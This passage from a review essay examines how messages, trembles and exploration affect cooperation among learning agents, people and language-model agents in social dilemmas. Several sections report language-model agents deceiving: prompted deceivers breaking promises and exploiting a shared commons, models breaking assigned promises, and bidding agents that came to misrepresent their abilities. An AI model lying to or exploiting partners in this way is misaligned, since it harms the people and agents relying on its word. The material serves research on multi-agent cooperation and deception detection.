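More recent work tests whether cooperation can survive a partner that is still learning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three social dilemmas, including one in which players exchange messages about privately known values before dividing some coins. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to greedy behaviour in all three games. Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's choices affect its partner's rewards during training, produced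 cooperation instead. These agents also resisted exploitation when Piche and colleagues fixed their policies and trained a selfish partner against them.

That test is unusually demanding, but it provides little evidence about cheap talk. The closest game without messages has different items to divide and makes their values public, so a difference in results between the two games could have several causes. The main comparison is also between training methods rather than exploration rates.

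### An experiment that could separate talk from exploration

To test whether exploration makes cheap talk more effective, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without a message channel, at several exploration rates. If more exploration raised cooperation by 20 percentage points without messages and by 50 with them, the additional 30 points would depend on the messages.

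Messages and actions should have separate exploration rates because exploring them is likely to have different effects. A random message may start a new handshake, while a random defection makes cooperation less reliable and teaches the agent that defecting is rewarded. Testing four action rates with no channel and with each of four message rates would give 20 combinations. Another control group could receive random messages, so that its agents had as many situations to learn about as those with a working channel. Every group would also need the same amount of training, unlike in Condorelli and Furlan's comparison.

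The researchers should then measure cooperation again with exploration switched off, so that any cooperation that came only from random choices would disappear. They should also turn off learning at the same moment, because a sudden drop in exploration can lead simple Q-learners to cooperate by mistake. In this phase, replacing real messages with random ones would show whether listeners respond to the real ones.

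A second test should let learning resume and introduce a new partner that learns to exploit the others. If cooperation survived, that would show much stronger stability than a high average during training does. The experiment should include a game that gives agents some reason to cooperate, such as a repeated donation game, and a donation game played only once for comparison.

None of the studies of cheap talk described so far has run this experiment, though several contain parts of it.

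| Study | Game | Runs without messages | Exploration varied | Measured after exploration stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 2026 | donation game on networks | no | yes, as mutation | no |
| Alexander | Prisoner's Dilemma on networks | yes | only through forgetting | no |
| Orzan and colleagues | public goods game | yes | no | no |
| Condorelli and Furlan | advice | no | yes, for both agents together | nearly, as it fades towards zero |
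| Calvano and colleagues | advice | no | yes, for the sender only | no, a little remains |

Alexander's model would need the fewest changes. Its agents already play with and without messages, and the weight on inventing a signal could serve as a separate exploration rate for messages. Setting that weight to zero once the agents had learned to cooperate would show whether cooperation depends on agents continually inventing new signals.

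## Experiments with people and language models that talk under noise

Many of the learning agents described so far had to work out what messages mean. People and language models already share a language, so a player who defects by accident can say so. But a deliberate defector can also claim it was an accident, so the partner has to decide whether to believe the claim.

### People who can explain themselves

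In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) had 312 people in Nottingham play a repeated donation game in pairs. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another round with the same partner. Each intended action had a 1/8 chance of turning into its opposite, and players could see what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended.

In half of the sessions, players also had to send a message with each action, either "I chose A" or "I chose B", where A meant cooperating. The partner saw the message and the actual action together, after making her own choice, so the message could influence only later rounds.

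The benefit of cooperating was either 2 or 1.5 times the cost, so the dilemma strength r was 1 or 2. Both dilemmas are much stronger than those in the network simulations of Song and colleagues. The table gives the share of players who meant to cooperate.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **r = 1, first round** | 47% | 60% |
| **r = 1, all rounds** | 33% | 44% |
| **r = 2, first round** | 39% | 28% |
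| **r = 2, all rounds** | 25% | 21% |

Talk helped in the milder game. It seems to have reduced cooperation in the harsher one, but the evidence for this is weaker. The fall in first-round cooperation just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the fall over all rounds could easily be due to chance.

The two games differ in whether cooperation can be an equilibrium without messages. Suppose both players use grim trigger, and so cooperate until the first defection and never again. If the game continues with probability w and actions tremble at rate ε, grim trigger is an equilibrium as long as r is below

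w(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) / [1 − w(1 − ε)²]

In this experiment the limit is 1.74, which lies between the values for the two games. If players could see each other's intentions and ignored accidents, the limit would be w/(1 − w), or 7, the same as without trembles. Complete honesty would therefore have made cooperation an equilibrium in both games. But a defector gains more by making up an excuse when people accept excuses more readily. Arechar and colleagues suggest that in the harsher game the claim "I meant to cooperate" wasn't credible, and that hearing it may have made players more suspicious.

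Messages matched intentions 78 per cent of the time in the milder game and 68 per cent in the harsher one. Nearly all the lies came from players who had meant to defect and claimed to have cooperated. Even so, players admitted about 60 per cent of their deliberate defections in each game.

When players defected and claimed they had meant to cooperate, the claim was true 24 per cent of the time in the milder game and 8 per cent in the harsher one. Partners seem to have sensed the difference, answering such claims with honest cooperation 33 per cent of the time in the milder game and 14 per cent in the harsher one.

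People also considered what their partner had done in the previous round. In the milder game, if the partner had cooperated in that round, people forgave an excused defection 52 per cent of the time and an admitted one 29 per cent of the time. If the partner had already used the excuse in that round, people forgave it only 16 per cent of the time.

In the harsher game, the one-fifth of players who usually opened by defecting and falsely claiming to have cooperated earned more per round than everyone else (0.43 versus an average of 0.24). In the milder game, players who usually opened by cooperating and honestly saying so earned more than the others (0.95 versus 0.85).

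But the advantage of honesty in the milder game was fragile. Arechar and colleagues inferred which strategies people were using and simulated them against one another. Always defecting while claiming to cooperate earned 1.09 per round, slightly less than the cooperative strategies, which earned between 1.10 and 1.14. Always defecting and admitting it earned 0.68, yet 22 per cent of players did that and only 6 per cent always lied. Cooperation probably benefited from a reluctance to lie that was unrelated to the payoffs. If players simply copied whoever did well, selection against the liars would be weak.

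Arechar and colleagues kept the tremble rate at 1/8 throughout, so their results can't show how cooperation depends on noise. By the formula above, reducing the rate to 1/10 would raise the limit to 2.16 and make cooperation an equilibrium in the harsher game as well. Arechar and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which noise reduced cooperation when players couldn't see each other's intentions.

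Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, varied the noise in what players observed about each other's actions. When players saw actions perfectly, talking before the game was enough to produce high and stable cooperation. When they saw actions with errors, talking beforehand still produced very high cooperation at the start, but players had to keep talking to maintain it. This fits the earlier example of Alice and Bob, who each thought the other was at fault, because a promise made at the beginning can't settle a later disagreement about what happened. The experiment shows that noise makes continued talk more valuable, not that noise makes people cooperate more.

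### Language models with trembling hands

Talk can also increase people's cooperation with language models in single encounters, according to a 2025 study by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, cited in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026). When language models play each other, experimenters can control both sides and read what each model wrote before it acted.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied language models that talk under noise in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, released in November. Every agent was a copy of Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google. Two agents played 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. An agent that defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got nothing. Each intended action flipped with probability 0.1. The prompt included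 a warning that unintended actions could happen, but not the rate.

The agents had one of three personas. The neutral agent received no instructions about its character. The benevolent agent was told to value its opponent's payoff as much as its own and to avoid deception, but to defend its score against exploitation. The deceptive agent was told to care more about its own payoff and that it might consider misleading its opponent. Each of the six possible pairings played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

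After choosing an action, each agent wrote one sentence, which its opponent read before the next round. The sentence could explain what had just happened or promise what the agent would do next.

The model's weights never changed. The prompt included the history of the game, so an agent could respond to earlier events, but it carried nothing over to the next game. These agents adapt within a game, but they do not learn in the sense used in earlier sections, where experience changes the policy.

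The prompt also gave the game a stated 70 per cent chance of continuing after each round. At that rate, only about one game in 31,000 would reach round 30, but every game did. With the stated odds and a tremble rate of 0.1, grim trigger is an equilibrium. The agents were therefore more like the people in Arechar and colleagues' milder game, who had some reason to cooperate.

### Recovering from mutual defection

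Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe two games between neutral agents. In the game without messages, one agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, as tit-for-tat players do after a tremble, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperation. In the game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote that it was defecting this time but hoped they could both cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating after that.

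Across all games, messages raised a neutral agent's probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22. If the two agents decided independently, it would take nearly six rounds on average for either of them to cooperate without messages, and about two and a half rounds with them.

The figure for silent agents is close to the tremble rate. The paper doesn't specify whether it counts the actions that occurred or the ones the agents intended. If it counts the actions that occurred, trembles alone could account for it, which would mean that silent agents almost never intended to make peace.

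Messages also made neutral agents more forgiving in general. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared the agents' choices with a library of known strategies. Without messages, neutral agents most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat that punish one defection several times, but with messages they resembled more forgiving versions.

With trembles, neutral pairs that could talk earned 2.33 per round, still well below the 3 that constant cooperation earns without trembles. Two agents that always meant to cooperate and ignored accidents would earn 2.89 with trembles, and two that always meant to defect would earn 1.29. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the agents' own decisions to defect, whether in retaliation or unprovoked, rather than directly from the accidents.

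### Who kept their promises

Neutral agents broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84 per cent. The benevolent and deceptive rates largely reflect the agents' prompts, which contained a request for honesty and a suggestion to deceive, respectively. The neutral rate is more informative because nothing in that prompt concerned honesty.

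Another measure is how much a partner could learn from an agent's messages about its next action. A perfect forecast of whether an agent will cooperate provides at most one bit. Beyond what could be predicted from what had just happened, messages from neutral and benevolent agents provided about half a bit. Messages from deceptive agents provided 0.02 bits, because these agents usually promised to cooperate whether or not they then did. They sent promises in 89 per cent of the rounds in which they defected and 75 per cent of those in which they cooperated.

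Believing a deceptive agent's excuses would almost always have been a mistake. In an analysis of 1,261 rounds in which such agents pledged to cooperate, there were only 25 in which the agent had intended to cooperate and a tremble reversed its choice. A classifier using only the messages distinguished these accidents from planned lies only a little better than chance, and one using the agents' written reasoning did no better than chance. A classifier using the model's internal activations, which an experimenter can inspect but the agent's opponent can't, separated them perfectly, although the test was small, with only 25 accidents.

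Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a tremble rate of 0.1 in every game. Their experiment shows that talk can reduce some of the harm trembles do, but it can't show that trembles help cooperation because it has no games without them for comparison. Running the same pairings at rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.2, with and without messages, would show whether agents ever cooperate more when their actions are less reliable.

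### Which persona would spread

Tirapongprasert and colleagues put the average payoffs into the replicator equation to see which persona would win in the long run. No agent in the experiment copied another, and the equation has no mutation term.

The payoffs in the paper's table, which match its results for games with messages, are as follows.

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
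|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The deceptive agent does worst against every kind of partner, so it dies out. In a single encounter, a false signaller always does better than an honest cooperator, but here the victim can retaliate for the rest of the game.

The contest between benevolent and neutral agents is much closer. Benevolent agents earn 0.01 more against neutral partners and 0.06 more against benevolent ones. With only 15 games for each pairing, differences this small could be due to chance, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues recalculated the outcome 2,000 times from random resamples of the games. With messages, a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70 per cent of the resamples. Without messages, a population of neutral agents was stable in 86 per cent and one of deceptive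 agents in 26 per cent. These percentages can add up to more than 100 because more than one population can be stable in the same resample.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the result as a flow toward benevolent cooperators, but the table shows that this flow would make everyone poorer, because neutral agents earn 2.33 from each other and benevolent agents only 1.90. Despite their instructions, benevolent agents meant to cooperate only 28 per cent of the time in silent games and 33 per cent in games with messages. With messages, their play came closest to a strict form of tit-for-tat that keeps defecting for three rounds after a partner's defection. At a tremble rate of 0.1, a partner who always means to cooperate gets through three rounds without defecting only 73 per cent of the time, so a strict agent often punishes accidents. Selection among these personas removes deception but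 does not favour the agents that cooperate best with each other.

### Excuses in a shared commons

Retaliation is much harder when several agents share a resource. In the second game, four agents each decide whether to harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters divide the apples equally, and cleaners get nothing that round. Waste grows by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so an average of two agents must clean each round to stop it building up. Too much waste reduces the harvest for everyone. Each agent's message goes to the whole group.

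Tirapongprasert and colleagues placed one agent of one persona among three of another. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Group | Messages | Lone agent | Each of the other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | no | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| | yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | no | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| | yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |
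| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | no | 4.03 | 1.72 | 9.19 |
| | yes | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 |

When agents could talk, a lone deceiver among benevolent agents nearly doubled its payoff, from 3.76 to 7.13, while each benevolent agent's payoff fell by about a third. The group's total payoff rose, so anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that communication had helped.

The deceiver promised to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested. In the silent games, the other three agents each cleaned about 62 per cent of the time, which gave 1.9 cleaners per round, just short of the two the group needs. With messages, they cleaned 71 to 78 per cent of the time, which gave 2.1 to 2.3 cleaners. That was enough to maintain the commons without the deceiver, which was free to harvest.

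Messages had the opposite effect on a lone neutral agent among benevolent ones, lowering its payoff from 4.03 to 1.50. The agent rarely lied about what it was doing, so talk got it to contribute, or at least to take less. But the group's total also fell, which Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute to too much cleaning and too little harvesting.

The same messages therefore led to opposite results in the two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can withhold cooperation from a liar without hurting anyone else, but in the commons, agents who stop cleaning to punish a liar also hurt each other.

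### Promises that the models did not make

Neutral agents broke promises at a low rate, whereas the main finding of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) was that nine models broke public promises in 56.6 per cent of cases. The models were then at or near the frontier and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and it hardly changed as groups grew from three to five agents.

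Shi and colleagues assigned these promises instead of having the models write them. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. Assigning the announcements let them cover every combination and give every model the same opportunities to deviate. The models played each of the six games only once, without trembles, and the prompt told each model to maximise its own payout.

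In the public goods game, the way announcements are assigned affects the score. Each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Contributing always lowers a player's own payoff. Because the assigned announcements cover every number from zero to five equally, a model that ignores them and keeps all its tokens will break five out of six, or 83 per cent. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the larger Qwen3 model each broke exactly that share at every group size, as expected if they treated the announcements as irrelevant. The smaller Qwen3 model kept every announcement, including those that lowered its payoff the most.

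Many of the broken promises also did no harm. In some games, such as one where a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the group goes, a player can gain by changing plans without making the group worse off. Models took such opportunities 73 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when the gain came at the group's expense.

Shi and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.1, to rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. Most of the reasoning showed little or no sign of awareness that a promise was being broken. They interpret this as the models pursuing payoffs without reflection, which would make the behaviour hard to catch by looking for deceptive reasoning. It could also mean that the models didn't treat an assigned announcement as a promise.

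They expect that models willing to break assigned promises would also break their own. The neutral Gemma agents are some evidence against this, since they broke only about one in a hundred of their own promises. But they ran on a smaller model and played a repeated game, where breaking a promise has consequences. An experiment could separate the effect of writing the promise from the effects of the game and the model by having the same model play otherwise identical games, writing its announcement in some and being assigned one in others.

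Equilibrium theory predicts that self-interested players will keep their tokens in a single encounter, as GPT-5 and some of the other models always did. People in Arechar and colleagues' harsher game often admitted to defecting even though lying would have earned them more, so the theory describes these models more accurately than people. The language-model study has no games without announcements, so it can't show whether announcements increased or reduced cooperation.

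### Steadier behaviour and more cooperation

The strongest claim that talk "stabilises" language models comes from Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They measured stability by how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next, so an agent that always defects counts as perfectly stable.

Their study, from September, covers 19,200 pairs of agents. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played four ten-round games. The prompt described each game in one of six ways, for example as a business or a social situation. In half of the games, each agent sent a sentence before both chose their actions. There were no trembles, so the only noise came from the random sampling of the models' output.

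Averaged over all 96 combinations of model, game and description, agents changed their action 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Messages reduced switching significantly in 71 combinations and increased it in five, all of which described the game in social or team terms. They had no clear effect in the other 20.

Qwen and Granite account for most of the reduction. Messages lowered switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Without Qwen and Granite, the average reduction would be 11 points instead of 45.

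Cooperation also rose, but by less. These results are for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which had the same payoffs as the game Tirapongprasert and colleagues used.

| Model | Switching, no messages | Switching, messages | Cooperation, no messages | Cooperation, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 13% | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95% | 24% | 48% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 22% | 72% | 82% |
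| Falcon 3 7B | 52% | 36% | 70% | 80% |
| **Average** | **69%** | **23%** | **59%** | **82%** |

Both agents cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds without messages and in 72 per cent with them. The average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 per round. All four models showed these gains, which are better evidence about cooperation than the fall in switching is.

It's less clear why messages raised the share of the same action, labelled A, by between 18 and 23 points in all four games. A is the worse choice for the player in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the game Harmony it's the better choice whatever the partner does. An agent that responded closely to its incentives would probably not change its behavior by such similar amounts in both games.

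The behaviour that messages removed is also odd. An agent that chose at random would switch at most half the time on average, but Qwen and Granite switched more than 90 per cent of the time because most of their agents alternated between the two actions. In Harmony, where alternating makes no sense, both Qwen agents alternated throughout in 591 of 600 games. Mutual retaliation can't explain this, because most of these pairs switched in unison, and two tit-for-tat players who start with the same action never switch. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating their last answer, but they didn't test this by varying how the prompt presents earlier rounds. If they are right, messages had some of their effect by correcting a quirk of two small models.

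Lorè and colleagues also tested whether a message's content matters. They took decisions from games with messages, replaced only the latest message, and recalculated how likely the agent was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 13 points compared with no message. Irrelevant text beginning "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7 points, but the same text raised it by 8 when labelled as a message from the partner. Qwen therefore responded to both the text's content and its apparent author.

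The effects were weaker in the other models. Falcon became slightly steadier whether the text was relevant or not. The partner's latest message made almost no difference to Gemma or Granite, so Granite's large overall improvement must have come from something that builds up over the game, such as earlier messages or writing its own. The comparison with meaningless text is close to the random-message control that studies of reinforcement learners have lacked, but it covers only one decision at a time.

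A further test shows that the models' responses to a message depended on whether it matched the partner's last action. When the partner had just cooperated, a message about putting the partner's own score first made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch than a message about mutual benefit did. When the partner had just defected, the selfish message made Gemma 24 points less likely to switch. Granite and Falcon showed a similar pattern, but the effect was much smaller in Qwen.

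### When the randomness or the channel changes

An earlier study of the same four models, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, February 2026), changed the amount of randomness. It used only the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with 100 games for each model and description. Lore and Heydari averaged cooperation over all agents in each round rather than following individual agents. They then fitted a smooth curve through the ten averages and measured how far the averages were from it, so a score of 0 means a perfect fit.

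With the usual random sampling, messages made the averages significantly smoother in 17 of 24 combinations of model and description, and significantly less smooth in none. For Qwen in a business setting, the typical distance from the curve fell from 0.41 to 0.005.

Lore and Heydari then set the sampling temperature to zero, so that a model always gives its most likely answer. Without messages, Qwen and Granite had a score of 0.52 in 11 of 12 combinations, about what an average that jumps between 0 and 1 every round would produce. Their instability therefore didn't depend on random sampling. Messages removed all or most of it in each of those 11 combinations.

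Randomness made these two models look more stable in the games without messages. Granite's score in the neutral setting was 0.52 without sampling and 0.19 with it. Random choices probably put some agents out of step with others, so their alternations partly cancelled out in the average, though each agent could still be switching nearly every round. This smoothing of the group's behaviour has nothing to do with cooperation.

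Messages could also disturb steady agents. Without messages, Falcon and Gemma behaved the same way in every round at zero temperature. In the social setting, messages made both fluctuate, and Falcon's score rose from 0 to 0.43. Lore and Heydari think friendly language conflicted with payoffs that reward defection.

Lore and Heydari also ran games on networks of 50 agents, where each agent sent one message to all its neighbours. Full sentences helped slightly or made no clear difference. When agents could send only one word, Qwen and Gemma became less stable on random networks than without messages, and so did Gemma on networks with hubs. Falcon still benefited on two of the three types of network. In games between pairs, the one-word limit had made little difference. They conclude that silence may be better than a very restricted channel, but the changes were small, at most about 0.02 where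 they were significant, and there were only ten networks for each model and network type.

Delays can also degrade a channel. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) varied how long messages took to arrive in a continuous Prisoner's Dilemma between two language-model agents. As the delay increased, mutual cooperation first fell and then rose again in both of the models tested. The fall could be because a late message may describe an intention that its sender has since abandoned. An experiment with a single moderate delay would have missed the later rise, so it is better to test several levels of any disturbance. Delayed messages still arrive with their wording intact, so the result doesn't show what would happen if agents misheard each other.

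## Noise in deployed agents

"Exploration during deployment" can describe several processes in agents built on language models. Suppose an agent that nearly always cooperates defects because the model sampled an unlikely word. That defection can act as a tremble, as exploration or as mutation, depending on what happens next.

### What becomes of a random choice

If the model is fixed and each encounter starts afresh, a slip is close to a tremble, because nobody learns from it. But a tremble flips an action after the agent has decided, whereas a language model often writes its reasoning and its message before acting. One unlikely word early on can change the reasoning, the message and the action, so that the agent announces a defection it would not normally consider.

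If the agent can see earlier rounds, the slip stays in its context and both sides may respond to it. The slip then works partly as exploration, because it can show how the partner reacts. It most resembles entropy-based exploration, since the model picks higher-rated options more often, although nobody added the randomness to help the agent learn. The agent loses what it learned when the context ends, unless it saves it in a memory file.

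Developers may also retrain a model on its own interactions. If they reward good results, sampling is exploration in the full sense, because choices that earned more become more likely. If they train the model to imitate its logs, accidental defections become examples to copy. Either way, every agent running on that model changes at once, whereas mutation in the evolutionary models changes one player at a time. Retraining can also have side effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by El and Zou in which agents fine-tuned to win an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully.

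True mutation occurs when people copy the prompt of a successful agent and alter it, since others can copy the altered prompt in turn.

### How random the outputs are

A language model chooses its next word by the Boltzmann rule, with probability proportional to e^(y/T), where y is the word's score and T is the temperature. Suppose the next word is the action, and "cooperate" scores 2 points more than "defect". The model then defects 12 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 1.8 per cent at T = 0.5. If the gap is only 0.2 points, it defects 45 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 40 per cent at T = 0.5. The same temperature therefore produces more slips when the scores are closer, so temperature is not itself an error rate.

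Models also differ in how they respond to temperature. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment based on matching pennies, Nemotron chose the less likely of two actions in about 37 per cent of replies at every temperature, because it favoured one action whatever its probability. For another model, Qwen3.8, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut the average error in following a stated random strategy from 17.6 to 9.1 percentage points.

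Language models can give different outputs for the same input even at zero temperature, where the output should always be the same. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this with five models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, running each test ten times with a fixed random seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times to 99.6 per cent of questions about following directions, but to only 50 per cent of college mathematics questions.

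Longer outputs varied more. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. Atil and colleagues suspect the differences come from the methods hosts use to save computing power, such as processing several users' requests together. When they ran a small Llama model on their own hardware without such methods, its output was the same every time. The models they tested are now old, so the percentages may no longer apply, but an operator can't assume that setting the temperature to zero removes all noise.

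### Temperature in repeated dilemmas

Changing the temperature can alter how a model responds to its partner. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), GPT-3.5 played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with various probabilities. At a temperature of 1.0, its cooperation rose roughly in proportion to the opponent's. At 0.1, it switched more sharply from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating, as the formula above predicts. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) reports that even at 0.1, a model's strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could vary greatly for the same prompt and game state.

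Average cooperation seems less sensitive to temperature. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same main result for the Prisoner's Dilemma at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in 50-round games. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agents preserved a resource at every temperature tested when they shared it equally, and their total payoff varied by less than about 5 per cent. When one agent had more power than the others, groups of GPT-4o-mini agents always exhausted the resource at every temperature.

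In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put 625 agents on a grid and gave each a random temperature. The agents' cooperation rates were distributed much as before. These studies give no sign that cooperation peaks at an intermediate temperature, although most of them compared only a few settings. They also did not test whether temperature matters more when agents can talk. Lore and Heydari's games at zero temperature, with and without messages, come closest to such a test.

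### How often agents need to recover

The experiment with Gemma agents used a tremble rate of 10 per cent. Two agents have 60 chances to err over 30 rounds, so the probability that neither errs is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.0018. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 0.94.

At an error rate of 10 per cent, the first error comes after about five rounds on average, and the result depends almost entirely on how well the agents recover. At 0.1 per cent, most pairs finish the game without an error. But in a million such games, about 58,000 would still contain one, and an agent that never forgives would then stop cooperating for good. An operator needs to know both how often agents err and how they respond to errors, and an experiment at 10 per cent provides evidence mainly about how they respond.

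### Breeding strategies under trembles

Several experiments let more successful language-model agents replace less successful ones. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 each for aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. They turned the strategies into code, so the models did not play the games themselves.

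Each population had 12 players. Each player had an attitude and, for every match, drew a random strategy with that attitude. After every pair had played 1,000 rounds, a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, replaced a random player. There was no mutation, so an attitude that died out could not return, and each run ended when only one attitude was left. In half of the conditions, each action flipped with probability 0.1.

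Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four newer American models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and with four Chinese models in *Not a Monolith* (2026). The table gives the shares of runs that ended with only aggressive players and with only cooperative players, averaged over models and prompt styles. Every run began with four players of each of the three attitudes, so each attitude would win a third of the time if payoffs made no difference.

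| Study | Aggressive, no trembles | Aggressive, trembles | Cooperative, no trembles | Cooperative, trembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, 2 models | 13% | 23% | 47% | 38% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, 4 American models | 13% | 29% | 48% | 37% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, 4 Chinese models | 13% | 35% | 44% | 32% |

Trembles raised the aggressive share for every model and prompt style, mostly by removing the disadvantage of aggression. Even in the last row, aggressive players won only about as often as expected by chance.

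This may be because trembles lowered the payoffs of cooperative pairs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the standard prompt, two cooperative players averaged 2.99 per round without trembles and 2.07 with them. Trembles alone would have lowered the average only to 2.89, as in the Gemma games, so most of the loss came from how the strategies reacted to them. When the prompt described a realistic situation such as a trade negotiation, the average fell only from 2.64 to 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that trembles also help aggressive players directly, because their partners can't be sure that a defection was deliberate.

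### When a language model supplies the mutations

In Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, the variation comes from the models rather than from flipped actions. Twelve agents took turns donating to one another, and each donation doubled in value. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote modified versions at a temperature of 0.8.

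Over ten generations, donations grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and shrank among GPT-4o agents, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Even with Claude, cooperation rose markedly in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Cooperation may need a certain amount of early generosity, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

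Vallinder and Hughes point out that Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and GPT-4o's less so. Cooperation could therefore have changed partly because of how the models rewrite strategies. The mutation term in the evolutionary models has no such bias, since it draws every strategy equally often. If rewriting were twice as likely to make a selfish prompt cooperative as to make a cooperative prompt selfish, two thirds of a population would end up cooperative without any selection.

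Pilgrim and colleagues show how to check for this. They had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, its prompt was replaced with a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt. When the market punished wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In a control condition, the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and which prompts to copy, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough that an experiment on cooperation should include the same control.

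Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used a mutation term closer to the standard one. Each of 512 simulated users chose one of three models and asked it for either a "collective" or a "selfish" strategy. Users copied one another by the Fermi rule with β = 1. Their choice of model and choice of strategy type each had a 0.25 per cent chance of mutating per generation, but actions were never randomly flipped.

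After 2,000 generations, 40 per cent of users were collective in a public goods game with groups of four, and 11 per cent with groups of 64. Mutation alone would have produced 50 per cent, so selection worked against collective strategies in both cases. Collective users exceeded 50 per cent only in small groups sharing a resource that could run out, where they reached 56 per cent. The larger public goods game was also a much harsher dilemma, because a contribution returned only 3 per cent of its value to the contributor, compared with half in a group of four. Willis and colleagues kept the mutation rate fixed, so they could not tell whether more or less mutation would have helped.

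The agents in these experiments could not talk to one another during a game. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ying and others that is closer to cheap talk. In that study, agents bidding for contracts repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. This resembles the spread of false signallers, although the agents changed by rewriting their own instructions rather than by copying one another.

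### When copies err together

Almost every calculation of trembles assumes that players err independently, but two copies of one model may not. Sampling gives each copy its own random draws, but both have the same weaknesses. Suppose a model defects by mistake in 10 per cent of rounds. It might have a 10 per cent chance of erring in every round, in which case two copies facing the same situation err independently. Or it might misread one situation in ten and always defect there, in which case both copies err together. An intermediate model might err half the time in a fifth of situations.

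| How the errors arise | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect | No error in 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance in every situation | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50% chance in a fifth of situations | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.8% |
| certain in a tenth of situations | 90% | 0% | 10% | 4.2% |

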